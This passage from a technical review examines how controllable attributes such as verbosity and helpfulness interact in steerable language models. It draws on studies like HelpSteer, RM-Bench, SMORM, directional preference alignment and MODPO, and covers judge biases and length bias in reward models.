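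A text counted as a success if the attribute moved in the requested direction. The attributes fell into three patterns, and success often peaked at a particular size of change, then dropped for more extreme ones, which is a good reason to test more than one step. Alhafni and colleagues scored only the attribute they had changed, so they filled in the diagonal of the response matrix but did not measure the off-target shifts. They could have measured those shifts from the same texts, since software extracts all the attributes automatically.

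Their test also shows that it may be impossible to hold every other setting fixed. The word count of a text is roughly the sum of its nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, so a user can't raise the word count and leave all of those counts unchanged, except within whatever slack the bins allow. Some off-target shift is then unavoidable, and a developer should record it without treating it as a training failure.

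Elgaar and Amiri (2024), in *LingGen*, examined how attributes affect each other's accuracy. LingGen is a small language model that takes target values for up to 40 linguistic attributes. The targets come from a real text, and the model tries to write a new text that matches them. In each of eight runs, Elgaar and Amiri picked 20 of the 40 attributes at random to control and generated 2,000 texts. They then calculated, for every pair of attributes,

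ΔMSE(i ← j) = average squared error in i when j is controlled − average squared error in i when it isn't

A negative number is a synergy, meaning that controlling j makes i more accurate. A positive number is a conflict. The main effects they highlight are:

| Attribute also controlled (j) | More accurate (synergy) | Less accurate (conflict) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence count | Words, characters and syllables per sentence | Dependent clauses |
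| Unique word ratio | – | Total words, lexical words, age at which people learn the words, readability |
| Reading time | Lexical sophistication, complex nominals, character count, characters per word | – |
| Numeral count | Sophisticated words, unique lexical words | – |

Several of these effects make sense. A text with few repeated words is harder to keep long and simple, and the sentence count helps determine the average sentence length. Elgaar and Amiri didn't expect the effect of numerals, and it could be chance. There are 1,560 ordered pairs of attributes, so without a correction for multiple tests, a threshold of p < 0.05 would produce about 78 false positives even if no attribute affected any other. Elgaar and Amiri also rescaled the results so that the largest effect on each attribute i was 1 or −1, so the published chart can't show whether one attribute is affected more than another.

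These interactions aren't off-target shifts in the usual sense. The error in word count can increase because texts become too long, too short or less predictable, and ΔMSE doesn't distinguish between these. All the targets in a request come from the same real text, so adding the sentence count gives the model more information about that text. The experiment shows whether this information helps the model match the other targets. A response matrix would instead show whether asking for more sentences changes the other attributes when their targets stay the same.

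### Cheaper measurements

A full response matrix requires many generated texts, so researchers often use measurements that don't require changing any settings. They may correlate human ratings in the training data, or score the model's outputs with reward models and correlate those scores.

Another measure is the conflict rate. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) calculates it from pairs of responses to the same prompt, dropping any pair that ties on either attribute. The rate is the share of the remaining pairs in which the two attributes rank the responses in opposite orders. It runs from 0%, when the attributes always agree, to 100%, when they always disagree. Unrelated attributes have a rate of about 50%, so even a fairly high rate doesn't necessarily indicate a trade-off. Lee and colleagues report the complementary figure, the share of pairs that two reward models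 put in the same order. On a summarisation task it was close to 50%, which they interpret as a sign that the objectives barely conflict.

If two scores follow a Gaussian distribution with correlation r, and both measurements use the same pool of responses, then

conflict rate = ½ − arcsin(r)/π

A correlation of 0.8 therefore corresponds to a conflict rate of about 20%. But the two can disagree completely when prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose a model writes two responses to an easy prompt and two to a hard one:

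| | Helpfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy prompt, response A** | 4 | 3 |
| **Easy prompt, response B** | 3 | 4 |
| **Hard prompt, response C** | 1 | 0 |
| **Hard prompt, response D** | 0 | 1 |

Across all four responses, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness is 0.8. The conflict rate is 100% because, for each prompt, the more helpful response is the less correct one. The correlation mostly reflects the difference between easy and hard prompts, which no setting can change.

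Real data can produce a similar disagreement. Tsoi and Dönmez found that in HelpSteer, the response rated more helpful was usually also rated more verbose, but the helpfulness and verbosity scores of their reference model's outputs had a slightly negative correlation. The two results come from different responses and different scorers, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

Measuring correlations or conflict rates can't replace changing the setting and comparing the outputs. Suppose two models have the same training data and write identical answers at the default verbosity of 3. Their correlations and conflict rates are then identical. But when a user lowers verbosity to 1, one model removes repetition, while the other removes warnings and becomes less helpful.

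Ong and colleagues' results show two ways in which correlations can mislead. First, the dominant pattern across the 67 behaviours explained about 9% of the variance in the outputs of unsteered models, whereas a single pattern, which mainly contrasted elaborate answers with terse ones, explained about 64% of the variance in the response matrix. Second, two behaviours can affect each other with opposite signs, which a correlation cannot show because it is symmetric. This happened in 18 to 26% of the pairs with significant effects both ways. In one model, for example, steering towards thoroughness increased the disclosure of uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty reduced thoroughness.

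The measurements that take fewer resources can still help a developer decide what to test. They are most informative for weight conditioning, where the shifts depend on how the rewards vary together among responses to the same prompt. Tsoi and Dönmez generated only one response per prompt, so their correlations also reflect differences between prompts.

### Errors in the judge

All these measurements depend on accurate scores, which developers often get from another language model. If this judge scores every response too low by the same amount, the error cancels out when the developer subtracts the baseline. The error may not cancel out if the judge changes between the two runs. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score school essays and found that upgrading from one version of Claude Sonnet to the next lowered scores by an average of 133 points out of 1,000.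 A developer who upgraded the judge halfway through filling in a response matrix might mistake such a drop for an effect of the settings.

A more serious problem is a judge whose score for one attribute depends on another. If this dependence is linear,

measured response matrix = J × true response matrix

where each entry of J gives the change in the judge's score for one attribute when another attribute truly rises by one point. An ideal judge has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

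The halo effect, which psychologists first described in human raters, is one such dependence. A rater's overall impression of a response influences the score for every attribute. Suppose a setting raises correctness by 0.6 and leaves helpfulness and coherence unchanged. If a judge scores each attribute by weighting it equally with the average of all three, the judge will report that correctness rose by 0.4 and the other two by 0.1 each. The judge's scoring alone makes each of the other two attributes appear to shift by 25% as much as correctness.

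Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara found signs of entangled attributes when they asked GPT-4 to rate news summaries on four attributes in a single output (*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, 2024). Its scores for coherence and factual consistency had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human experts. The experts gave most summaries high marks for consistency, which would lower their correlation but seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. In a separate test with GPT-3.5, the model's coherence scores agreed less well with the experts' scores when it rated coherence third or fourth instead of first.

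*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports similar correlations on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of difficult user questions. Four judges rated chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. When the judges rated one criterion at a time, the scores changed considerably but the ranking of the chatbots stayed the same. Feuer and colleagues conclude that rating the criteria together didn't cause the problem. A stable ranking is weak evidence for this, because it doesn't show whether the correlations between criteria stayed as high.

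High correlations between criteria don't prove a halo effect, since a good chatbot may really be better on most criteria. Sunkavalli tried to separate the halo effect from real differences in quality by estimating the quality of each essay, the harshness of each judge and the difficulty of each criterion, and measuring the correlations that these didn't explain. On 977 Portuguese essays, the remaining correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across the 12 judges. In a follow-up on two sets of English essays, no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of two trained human raters. But the estimates for the human raters varied greatly with the method of calculation, so Sunkavalli treats the comparison with humans as unresolved.

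When six of the judges in the study scored each criterion in a separate request, the median halo correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This was an exploratory test on essays, and the size of the improvement may not carry over to chat responses. Separate requests are still a sensible default for a response matrix, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses them for its main results for the same reason. Hiding the settings and any earlier scores from the judge also makes sense. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested the effect of earlier scores by adding made-up ones to the prompt, and concluded that they compromise the judge's independence.

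Length bias can create a false shift or hide a real one. Suppose a judge adds 0.3 points of helpfulness for every point of verbosity, and a setting raises verbosity by 0.8 points. If true helpfulness doesn't change, the helpfulness score still rises by 0.24. If true helpfulness falls by 0.24, the score stays the same. Adjusting the scores statistically for length is only a partial fix, because it could also remove a real effect. For example, when a low verbosity setting makes the model leave out useful advice, the answer is less helpful partly because it is shorter.

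Tsoi and Dönmez found a related problem in UltraFeedback, a dataset with GPT-4 ratings. They trained models to improve helpfulness along with either honesty, truthfulness or instruction-following. In all three cases, the second attribute's score fell at every weight, which looked like a trade-off, but the models were also writing long, repetitive answers. When the researchers generated new answers with a restriction on repetition, average length fell by 59% and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, a large change for scores that run from about 0 to 1. The experiment doesn't show whether the new answers were better or the reward model gave repetitive answers lower scores regardless of their quality.

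Tsoi and Dönmez scored their models with a reward model whose training data included HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, the same datasets they used to train those models. As they point out, a constant bias wouldn't affect the direction of their comparisons, but a shared bias may not be constant. If annotators rate long answers as more helpful than they are, a model trained on their ratings learns to write longer answers when a user raises the helpfulness setting. A reward model trained on the same ratings then counts the extra length as helpfulness, so some of the unintended shift is scored as success on the intended attribute.

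LingGen uses the same software to label its training texts and to score its outputs. This is less of a problem than it would be for attributes rated by people, because software can count words without a rater's biases. For attributes such as helpfulness, a developer can use a scorer trained on different ratings, but both sets of annotators may prefer long answers.

Testing the judge directly, by editing responses to change one attribute at a time, is more informative. For example, adding a sentence that repeats an earlier point should raise verbosity and may lower coherence, but shouldn't raise helpfulness. Replacing a correct date with a wrong one should lower correctness, and perhaps helpfulness, but not coherence. If human raters score the same edits without knowing their purpose, the differences between their scores and the judge's can be used to estimate the errors in J.

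## How strongly is verbosity tied to helpfulness in ratings and reward models?

Human ratings of verbosity and helpfulness are weakly correlated, at 0.26 in HelpSteer and 0.06 in HelpSteer2. Many reward models still score answers higher for being long and detailed, sometimes enough to rank a wrong answer above a right one.

### What the annotators scored

For HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues had a language model write four responses to each of about 10,500 prompts. One annotator scored each response, without comparing it with the others. In outline, the guidelines for the five attributes ask:

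- **Helpfulness:** How useful is the response, and does it fit the spirit of the request?
- **Correctness:** Are the facts right, and does the response cover everything the prompt required?
- **Coherence:** Is it clear and consistent, without repetition?
- **Complexity:** How much education or expertise does the language call for?
- **Verbosity:** How wordy or detailed is it, given what the prompt asked for?

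A verbosity score of 0 means the response is as concise as it can be, 2 means its length is adequate, and 4 means it is particularly long or detailed for the prompt. In the guidelines' example, a plain "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct, while an answer that also restates the question and gives reasons is verbose. Because the score depends on the prompt, two responses of the same length can get different scores. The top score covers both "rich and insightful detail" and rambling, so the scale doesn't separate useful detail from padding.

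### The correlations in HelpSteer and HelpSteer2

| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Response length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Verbosity accounts for 7% of the variance in helpfulness scores in HelpSteer and 0.4% in HelpSteer2, while correctness accounts for 73% and 89%. These figures are squared correlations, which give the share of the variance in one score that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for.

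These tables don't include the correlation between complexity and verbosity, and it can't be worked out from the other figures. In HelpSteer, the two attributes have correlations of 0.24 and 0.26 with helpfulness, so their correlation with each other could be almost anything, from −0.88 to nearly 1. They are separate by definition, since a one-line answer in legal jargon is complex but not verbose.

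Wang and colleagues also found that the other four attributes in HelpSteer together explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness, compared with 72.7% for correctness alone. Among responses with the same correctness score, the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness can therefore be no more than about 0.12 in either direction.

HelpSteer's annotators rated wordier responses as more helpful, but their correctness ratings account for almost all of this association. The longer responses may have covered more of what the prompt required, which counts towards correctness. A halo effect could also have raised both the helpfulness and correctness scores, and the ratings alone can't rule this out.

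### Why the link weakened

Wang and colleagues take the drop from 0.26 to 0.06 as a sign that verbosity influenced HelpSteer2's annotators less. The annotation procedure did become stricter. At least three people scored each response, they scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other, and the team and its contractor threw out about half of the annotations.

However, the average response also grew from 497 to 1,493 characters, while the average prompt shrank from 2,492 to 713. The average verbosity score rose from 1.5 to 2.0, the score for adequate length. Extra words are likely to supply something missing when a response is too short, but they add less and may get in the way once it is long enough. A correlation measures only a straight-line trend, so it can be close to zero around the best length even if much shorter or much longer answers are worse.

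Some of HelpSteer2's responses also came from SteerLM models with randomly chosen attribute settings. If the models followed those settings even roughly, they would have written some short, helpful responses and some wordy, unhelpful ones, which would weaken the correlation. HelpSteer2's smaller spread of verbosity scores explains very little of why the correlation is low, since a standard correction for it raises the correlation only from 0.06 to about 0.07.

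HelpSteer2's annotators agreed less about verbosity than about helpfulness. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement rose from 0.34 initially to 0.55 in the final dataset for verbosity, and from 0.47 to 0.79 for helpfulness. Part of this gap may come from the narrower range of verbosity scores and from the final filter, which removed responses when annotators disagreed about their helpfulness. If the rest is random error, the noisy labels would make the helpfulness setting affect verbosity more than the verbosity setting affects helpfulness, though both unintended effects should be small because the two attributes are so weakly correlated.

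### Better content or a taste for length?

There are three common explanations for why longer answers score well, and each needs its own evidence:

- Longer answers contain more of what the user asked for.
- Raters prefer the longer of two equally good answers.
- Reward models favour length more than raters do.

HelpSteer's ratings fit the explanation about content, unless a halo effect produced the pattern. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates content from length more directly. In its experiment, language models compared original answers with versions that were either padded with filler that didn't improve them or cut short so that they lost content.

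Four of the judges preferred the complete answer to the truncated one in 88 to 100% of cases. Three of these four also preferred padded answers, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44, where zero means no preference. The fourth, Claude, leaned slightly towards the unpadded answer (−0.12). A judge can therefore prefer more complete answers and still reward padding.

It is harder to show that people do the same. Chosen responses in preference datasets tend to be longer than rejected ones, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) attributes reward models' use of length as a proxy for quality to this difference. But the same difference would appear if longer responses were simply better. HelpSteer's limit of 0.12 comes closer to a comparison at equal quality, and it allows only a small preference for wordiness, unless that preference had already affected the correctness scores.

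### What reward models add

*Reward Bias Substitution* lists studies from 2020 to 2026 that found reward models' scores rising with length regardless of content, and cites two from 2026 that found such biases in the best current reward models. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes work from 2023 that found reward models could learn to score longer responses higher even when the extra text didn't help.

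A reward model can develop this bias even if its raters have none. Suppose raters score quality alone, and quality happens to have a correlation of 0.25 with length. The reward model can measure length exactly, but its estimate of quality contains noise with variance n. If quality and length each have a variance of 1, the best linear prediction of a rating gives an answer this much extra credit for each standard deviation of length:

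0.25 × n / (1 + n − 0.25²)

The extra credit is zero if the model measures quality perfectly, 0.13 if n is 1, and 0.20 if n is 4. The model relies more on length when good answers are harder to recognise. This is sensible for ordinary answers, but it becomes a problem when developers train another model to get high scores, because that model can add length without adding quality.

*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests how far style can override content. For each of 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, maths, code and safety, the researchers collected a correct and an incorrect answer, mostly written by GPT-4o. They produced a concise version of each answer, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with formatting such as headings and lists. In one example, a reward model gave a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48. Changing "superposition"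 to "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

They tested nearly 40 reward models. The table shows how often three of them preferred the correct answer, where a more elaborate answer is one with more detail or more formatting:

| Reward model | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
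|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best average score, but it did worse than chance when the wrong answer was more elaborate, with an accuracy of only 28.4% on maths and 30.7% on code. SOLAR showed the opposite pattern and did better when the wrong answer was more elaborate.

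More recent reward models also differ in whether they favour verbose or concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. One, based on the language model DeBERTa, chose the correct solution 83.7% of the time when that solution was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. The other four were 7 to 25 percentage points more accurate when the correct solution was concise. Skywork models showed opposite biases in the two studies, so the bias may depend on the model version or on how the researchers rewrote the answers. A developer can't assume that a reward model favours length without testing it.

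These experiments show that length and style affect reward models' scores when they shouldn't, but not that they affect reward models more than people. Liu and colleagues compared the models with the correct answers, and people might also have preferred some of the detailed wrong ones. *AudioJudge* (2025) comes closer to a comparison with people by using pairs of spoken chatbot answers with tied ratings. All the audio models it tested as judges tended to prefer the longer answer. But these models judged speech and were not reward models for text, so there is still little evidence that reward models exaggerate people's preference for length.

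### Separate scores for correctness and verbosity

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a separate verbosity score helps a reward model separate verbosity from correctness. They plotted correctness and verbosity scores from Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the largest reward model NVIDIA trained on HelpSteer2, for the concise and detailed plain-text versions of each answer. Ideally, correct answers would score high on correctness at either length, and detailed answers would score high on verbosity whether or not they were correct.

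Correctness scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only on the safety prompts, where the difference is large because one answer typically refuses a harmful request and the other complies. In maths and code, where one wrong step can spoil an otherwise identical answer, the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the model struggles to disentangle correctness from other factors in maths and code, but their plot mainly shows that it often failed to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They don't report how the correctness score differs between concise and detailed versions of the same answer, which would show whether verbosity affects it. The accuracy figures give indirect evidence. Nemotron's accuracy was 25 points lower when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one than when the correct answer was, compared with a 42-point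 difference for the Skywork model. Nemotron's separate scores may have helped, but it is also far larger and was trained on different data.

### Training one score and several attributes together

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a different way to get better attribute scores. Their model, SMORM, has one shared network with two outputs, called heads. The single-score head learns from pairs in which one response was preferred, and the multi-attribute head learns from ratings such as HelpSteer2's. Training minimises the usual loss for preference pairs plus the squared errors in the predicted ratings.

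Zhang and colleagues argue that each head makes up for a weakness in the other. Preference pairs are plentiful but don't record why one response was better. Attribute ratings are more detailed, but good ones are scarce, with only about 20,000 rated responses in HelpSteer2. Training on the ratings forces the shared network to represent several kinds of quality, while training on the pairs teaches it to rank better responses above worse ones.

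They support this with two mathematical results. One is that joint training reduces the error of both heads, because each kind of data gives more information about the parameters of the shared network. This holds for large datasets, and assumes that the network can fit both kinds of data without systematic error. The other result is a lower limit on the average attribute score:

average attribute score ≥ c × single score − ε

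The constants c and ε depend on the data. The proof assumes that the attribute ratings together tend to rise with the single score. This puts a lower bound on the average attribute rating of a response with a high single score, although the bound means little if ε is large. The average includes complexity and verbosity, so a response could reach the bound partly by being long and difficult. The result therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will separate verbosity from quality.

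The measured scores are more informative. Zhang and colleagues trained one multi-attribute model on HelpSteer2 alone and another jointly with 40,000 preference pairs, then tested both on RM-Bench. For each attribute, they subtracted the wrong answer's score from the correct answer's. In each cell below, the first number is for the model trained alone and the second for the jointly trained one, in normalised units:

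| Attribute | Same style | Correct answer concise | Correct answer detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.08 → 0.43 | 0.26 → 0.28 | −0.11 → 0.57 |
| Correctness | 0.00 → 0.43 | 0.32 → 0.44 | −0.32 → 0.43 |
| Coherence | 0.07 → 0.29 | −0.28 → 0.25 | 0.41 → 0.34 |
| Complexity | 0.17 → −0.02 | −0.56 → −0.30 | 0.90 → 0.26 |
| Verbosity | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.33 | 0.05 → −0.30 |

In the model trained alone, the correctness score hardly measured correctness. The average gap between correct and incorrect answers was zero when both had the same style, and when the styles differed, the concise answer scored 0.32 higher whether it was right or wrong. After joint training, the gap was 0.43 or 0.44 in all three conditions, so on average style no longer affected it. The helpfulness score also improved, but it now favoured detailed answers, with a gap of 0.57 when the correct answer was detailed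 and 0.28 when it was concise.

Both models gave detailed answers higher complexity scores, even though HelpSteer2 defines complexity by language and expertise. Longer explanations may use more advanced language, or the models may be using length as a proxy for complexity. Either way, the scores suggest a link between complexity and length that the published correlations don't cover.

In the model trained alone, the verbosity scores barely distinguished concise answers from detailed ones. In the jointly trained model they appear reversed, since the correct answer scored higher on verbosity when it was the concise one. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they normalised the scores. They may have reversed the sign by multiplying verbosity by a negative weight. If they didn't, the verbosity head isn't measuring verbosity.

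Joint training raised the multi-attribute head's accuracy on RM-Bench from 52.0% to 64.4% in a 7-billion-parameter model. Some of this gain must come from the additional preference pairs. When Zhang and colleagues instead made the pairs from HelpSteer2's own ratings, which added no new responses, accuracy rose only from 49.2% to 53.0% in a smaller model.

They also trained language models against SMORM's single-score head and against an ordinary reward model. Training against the ordinary reward model raised complexity and verbosity but lowered helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Training against SMORM raised all five. This illustrates what can happen when developers optimise a flawed reward, but the scores came from SMORM's own multi-attribute head, which shares a network with the single-score head used in training. GPT-4o also preferred the SMORM-trained model's answers, by 75.7% to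 23.8% in one comparison, but its instructions were to reward the level of detail, which favours longer answers.

### When length is part of being helpful

Someone who asks how to freeze rice needs the advice about cooling, and including it makes the answer longer. A reward model should score that answer higher for its content. The extra words in the padded answers and the long, wrong explanation of Schrödinger's cat, by contrast, did not help the user. A link between length and reward is therefore evidence of bias only when the content is held fixed or the extra content is useless.

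*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) proposes FLIP, which rewards length only indirectly, by scoring a response on how accurately another model can reconstruct the user's instruction from it. Extra detail raises the score if it is on topic, and irrelevant text lowers it because it suggests a different instruction. Models trained with FLIP improved on several benchmarks without writing noticeably longer answers. But text can be on topic without being useful. Restating the question should make it much easier to reconstruct, and HelpSteer's guidelines give such restatement as an example of verbosity.

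HelpSteer2's training experiments also suggest that better answers needn't be longer. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on their weighted sum of helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which doesn't directly reward verbosity. The model's MT Bench score rose from 7.96 to 8.13, while its average response shortened slightly, from 1,514 to 1,497 characters. But its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 60% to 56%.

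Answers can get longer even when developers reward content explicitly, for example by having a judge score them against a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer) instead of using a reward model trained on preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90.2% of the rubric weight was on things an answer should include. Longer answers to the same prompt met more of these criteria but did no better on the criteria about what to leave out. Each item may be a legitimate part of a helpful answer, but with so little weight on leaving things out, a model scores higher by covering every item, even when the user would have preferred a shorter answer.

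## What happens when verbosity gets its own setting?

A separate verbosity setting usually makes answers shorter or longer, as requested. Moderate cuts in length tend to do little harm, and shorter answers are sometimes more accurate. Severe cuts leave answers unhelpful, incomplete or wrong. It is less clear whether a user can lower only verbosity, because the two main experiments with reward weights adjusted verbosity and helpfulness with a single control.

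### Directional preference alignment

Wang, Lin and colleagues designed directional preference alignment (DPA) in 2024 for users who want helpful answers without the usual length. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, as a reward model on the HelpSteer and UltraFeedback datasets. It gives each response ten scores from 0 to 100, five for each dataset. DPA uses the verbosity score, learned from HelpSteer's human ratings, and a helpfulness score that averages UltraFeedback's ratings for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 supplied the UltraFeedback ratings, so the verbosity and helpfulness scores were learned from different raters judging different responses.

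The user's preference is a direction, a pair of numbers ⟨v₁, v₂⟩ whose squares sum to 1. The system prompt passes these numbers to the model, which should then maximise

v₁ × helpfulness + v₂ × verbosity

Suppose one response scores 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, and a shorter one scores 62 and 40. The longer response scores higher under the direction ⟨1, 0⟩, by 70 to 62, but the shorter one scores higher under ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩, by 25.6 to 20.

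A round of training has four steps:

1. Take a prompt and sample five directions.
2. Generate 16 responses for each direction.
3. Score the responses and keep the best one for each direction.
4. Fine-tune the model on the responses kept, with each direction in the system prompt.

Wang, Lin and colleagues trained their weight-conditioned model in four rounds, alternating between two halves of the UltraFeedback prompts so that the model never wrote new training responses to prompts it had just learned from. In the first round no model could follow a direction yet, so they trained a level-conditioned SteerLM model to write that round's responses, 80 for each prompt at various requested scores.

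The trained directions ran from ⟨1, 0⟩, which ignores verbosity, to ⟨0.71, −0.71⟩, which penalises a point of verbosity as heavily as it rewards a point of helpfulness. None rewarded verbosity. The team argued that doing so was unnecessary because the helpfulness and verbosity rewards rise together, so training for helpfulness would lengthen the answers anyway.

To test the model, the researchers generated answers to 2,000 prompts in each of ten directions and plotted average helpfulness against average verbosity. The resulting curve, or frontier, shows how helpful the model is at each level of verbosity. It moved outwards with every round, and from the first round on it lay beyond the results for SteerLM and Zephyr-β. Other developers had trained Zephyr-β from the same checkpoint using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate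 reward model.

Comparing models at equal verbosity is fairer than comparing helpfulness alone, because no model can win just by writing more. But Wang, Lin and colleagues measured the frontier with the same reward model they had used to choose the training responses. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with reference answers, DPA still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. They suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo have different preferences.

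DPA's advantage over SteerLM may come from differences in training and prompting rather than from using weights instead of levels. DPA trained on the best of many responses for four rounds, while SteerLM learned to imitate existing ones. For each verbosity level, the team also prompted SteerLM with the highest helpfulness score found in UltraFeedback at that level, a combination the training data would rarely contain.

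The experiment shows that one model can offer a range of trade-offs, but it doesn't show that the attributes can be changed independently. Which of the 16 responses is picked depends only on the ratio between the two weights, so the user can set only how much helpfulness to give up for each one-point drop in verbosity. The user can't ask for less verbosity at the same helpfulness. The team also didn't report what happened to correctness, coherence or complexity, though their reward model scores all three.

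Directions outside the trained range are another problem. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that generates responses from several directions near the one the user requested, then keeps the response that scores best on the requested direction. On directions poorly represented in training, this method won up to 69% of comparisons against drawing the same number of responses from the requested direction alone. Nearby directions can stand in for the requested one because they favour nearly the same responses. Rotating a direction by 5° or 10° gave scores that correlated at about 0.98 to 0.99 with the originals. The gain suggests that the model follows unfamiliar directions less well, much as level-conditioned models do worse on rare combinations. The method requires several responses and a reward model for every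 request.

### One model for each weight

Tsoi and Dönmez studied verbosity with multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), an extension of DPO. Let d be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with a fixed reference model. DPO trains the model to increase σ(βd), where β limits how far it moves from the reference. MODPO replaces βd with

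z = (βd − (1 − w) × m) / w

Here w is the weight on helpfulness, and m is the amount by which a reward model for the other attribute prefers the more helpful response. Training pushes z towards the difference in helpfulness that the preference pairs imply. Rearranging the formula shows what the model learns:

βd = w × (difference in helpfulness) + (1 − w) × m

Suppose the more helpful response leads by 1 on helpfulness but trails by 2 on concision. With w = 0.8, the total is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the model learns to favour the helpful response. With w = 0.4, it is 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8, and the model learns to favour the concise one.

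MODPO trains a separate model for each value of w, so the user chooses a model instead of writing a number in the prompt. Lee and colleagues train one model that takes the weights and a description of each objective as input. The trade-off is the same in principle, and in MODPO a single value, w, again sets both weights.

Tsoi and Dönmez paired helpfulness with seven other attributes. They trained Llama-2-7B on the four pairs from HelpSteer, and Alpaca-7B on the three from UltraFeedback. For verbosity, they trained once towards longer answers and once towards shorter ones. Each model answered 400 held-out prompts, and they rated the answers with ArmoRM, a reward model that scores each attribute separately.

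Before this training, they measured two things to predict which attributes could improve together. One was the correlation between ArmoRM's scores for the two attributes on the reference model's answers. The other was the conflict rate, the share of rated response pairs in which the better response on one attribute is the worse one on the other.

| Attribute paired with helpfulness | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
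|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.981 | 0.027 | 5 of 5 |
| Coherence | 0.911 | 0.067 | 5 of 5 |
| Complexity | 0.095 | 0.202 | 2 of 5 |
| More verbosity | −0.162 | 0.226 | 1 of 6 |
| Less verbosity | 0.162 | 0.774 | 0 of 6 |
| Honesty | 0.854 | 0.181 | 0 of 5 |
| Instruction-following | 0.879 | 0.164 | 0 of 5 |
| Truthfulness | 0.810 | 0.192 | 0 of 5 |

The two verbosity rows describe the same data. Reversing the preferred direction flips the sign of the correlation and changes the conflict rate from 0.226 to 1 − 0.226.

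Correctness and helpfulness behaved almost as one attribute. Helpfulness rose from 0.621 to 0.702 at w = 0.1, where correctness had 90% of the weight, but only to 0.668 at w = 0.8, where helpfulness had most of the weight.

The counts in the last column are stricter than the average scores, which improved for both complexity and helpfulness at all five weights. Tsoi and Dönmez probably left out gains too small to distinguish from chance, though they don't state their rule for counting.

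They also tested two ways to avoid training a model for every weight, this time using helpfulness and harmlessness. Blending the two models nearest to a requested weight gave scores that differed from a directly trained model's by an average of 1.11 points on helpfulness and 1.18 on harmlessness. Using only the nearest model gave average differences of 1.06 and 2.32. Across the full range of weights, the scores span about 11 and 16 points, so either shortcut gives a usable but rough approximation. They didn't try either one on verbosity, where length can change abruptly between neighbouring weights.

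### Training towards shorter answers

The table gives the average number of words per answer for the models trained towards concision, with ArmoRM's helpfulness score in brackets. The token limits apply to the training examples. The 512-token limit excluded about two thirds of the response pairs, while the 2,048-token limit kept nearly all of them.

| Weight on helpfulness | 512-token limit | 2,048-token limit | 2,048-token limit, repetition restricted |
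|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 174 (0.628) | 202 (0.621) | 88 (0.600) |
| 0.1 | 82 (0.599) | 41 (0.573) | 33 (0.537) |
| 0.2 | 90 (0.620) | 46 (0.582) | 35 (0.547) |
| 0.4 | 102 (0.644) | 84 (0.628) | 52 (0.592) |
| 0.6 | 182 (0.660) | 125 (0.684) | 99 (0.645) |
| 0.8 | 416 (0.649) | 217 (0.696) | 141 (0.668) |
| 0.9 | 536 (0.624) | 275 (0.690) | 154 (0.674) |

With the 512-token limit, raising the weight w from 0.1 to 0.9 increased average length from 82 words to 536, about three times the reference model's 174. The model at w = 0.9 still had a small incentive to be concise, but training for helpfulness overwhelmed it. Despite the extra length, its helpfulness score was slightly below the reference model's.

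The 2,048-token results look better for concision, in large part because the reference model's answers were repetitive. At w = 0.6, answers were 38% shorter than the reference model's and scored 0.063 higher for helpfulness. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again with a penalty on repeated words and a block on repeated four-token sequences, the reference model's average fell from 202 words to 88. Compared with this reference, answers at w = 0.6 were more helpful but slightly longer, and no weight gave answers that were both less verbose and more helpful.

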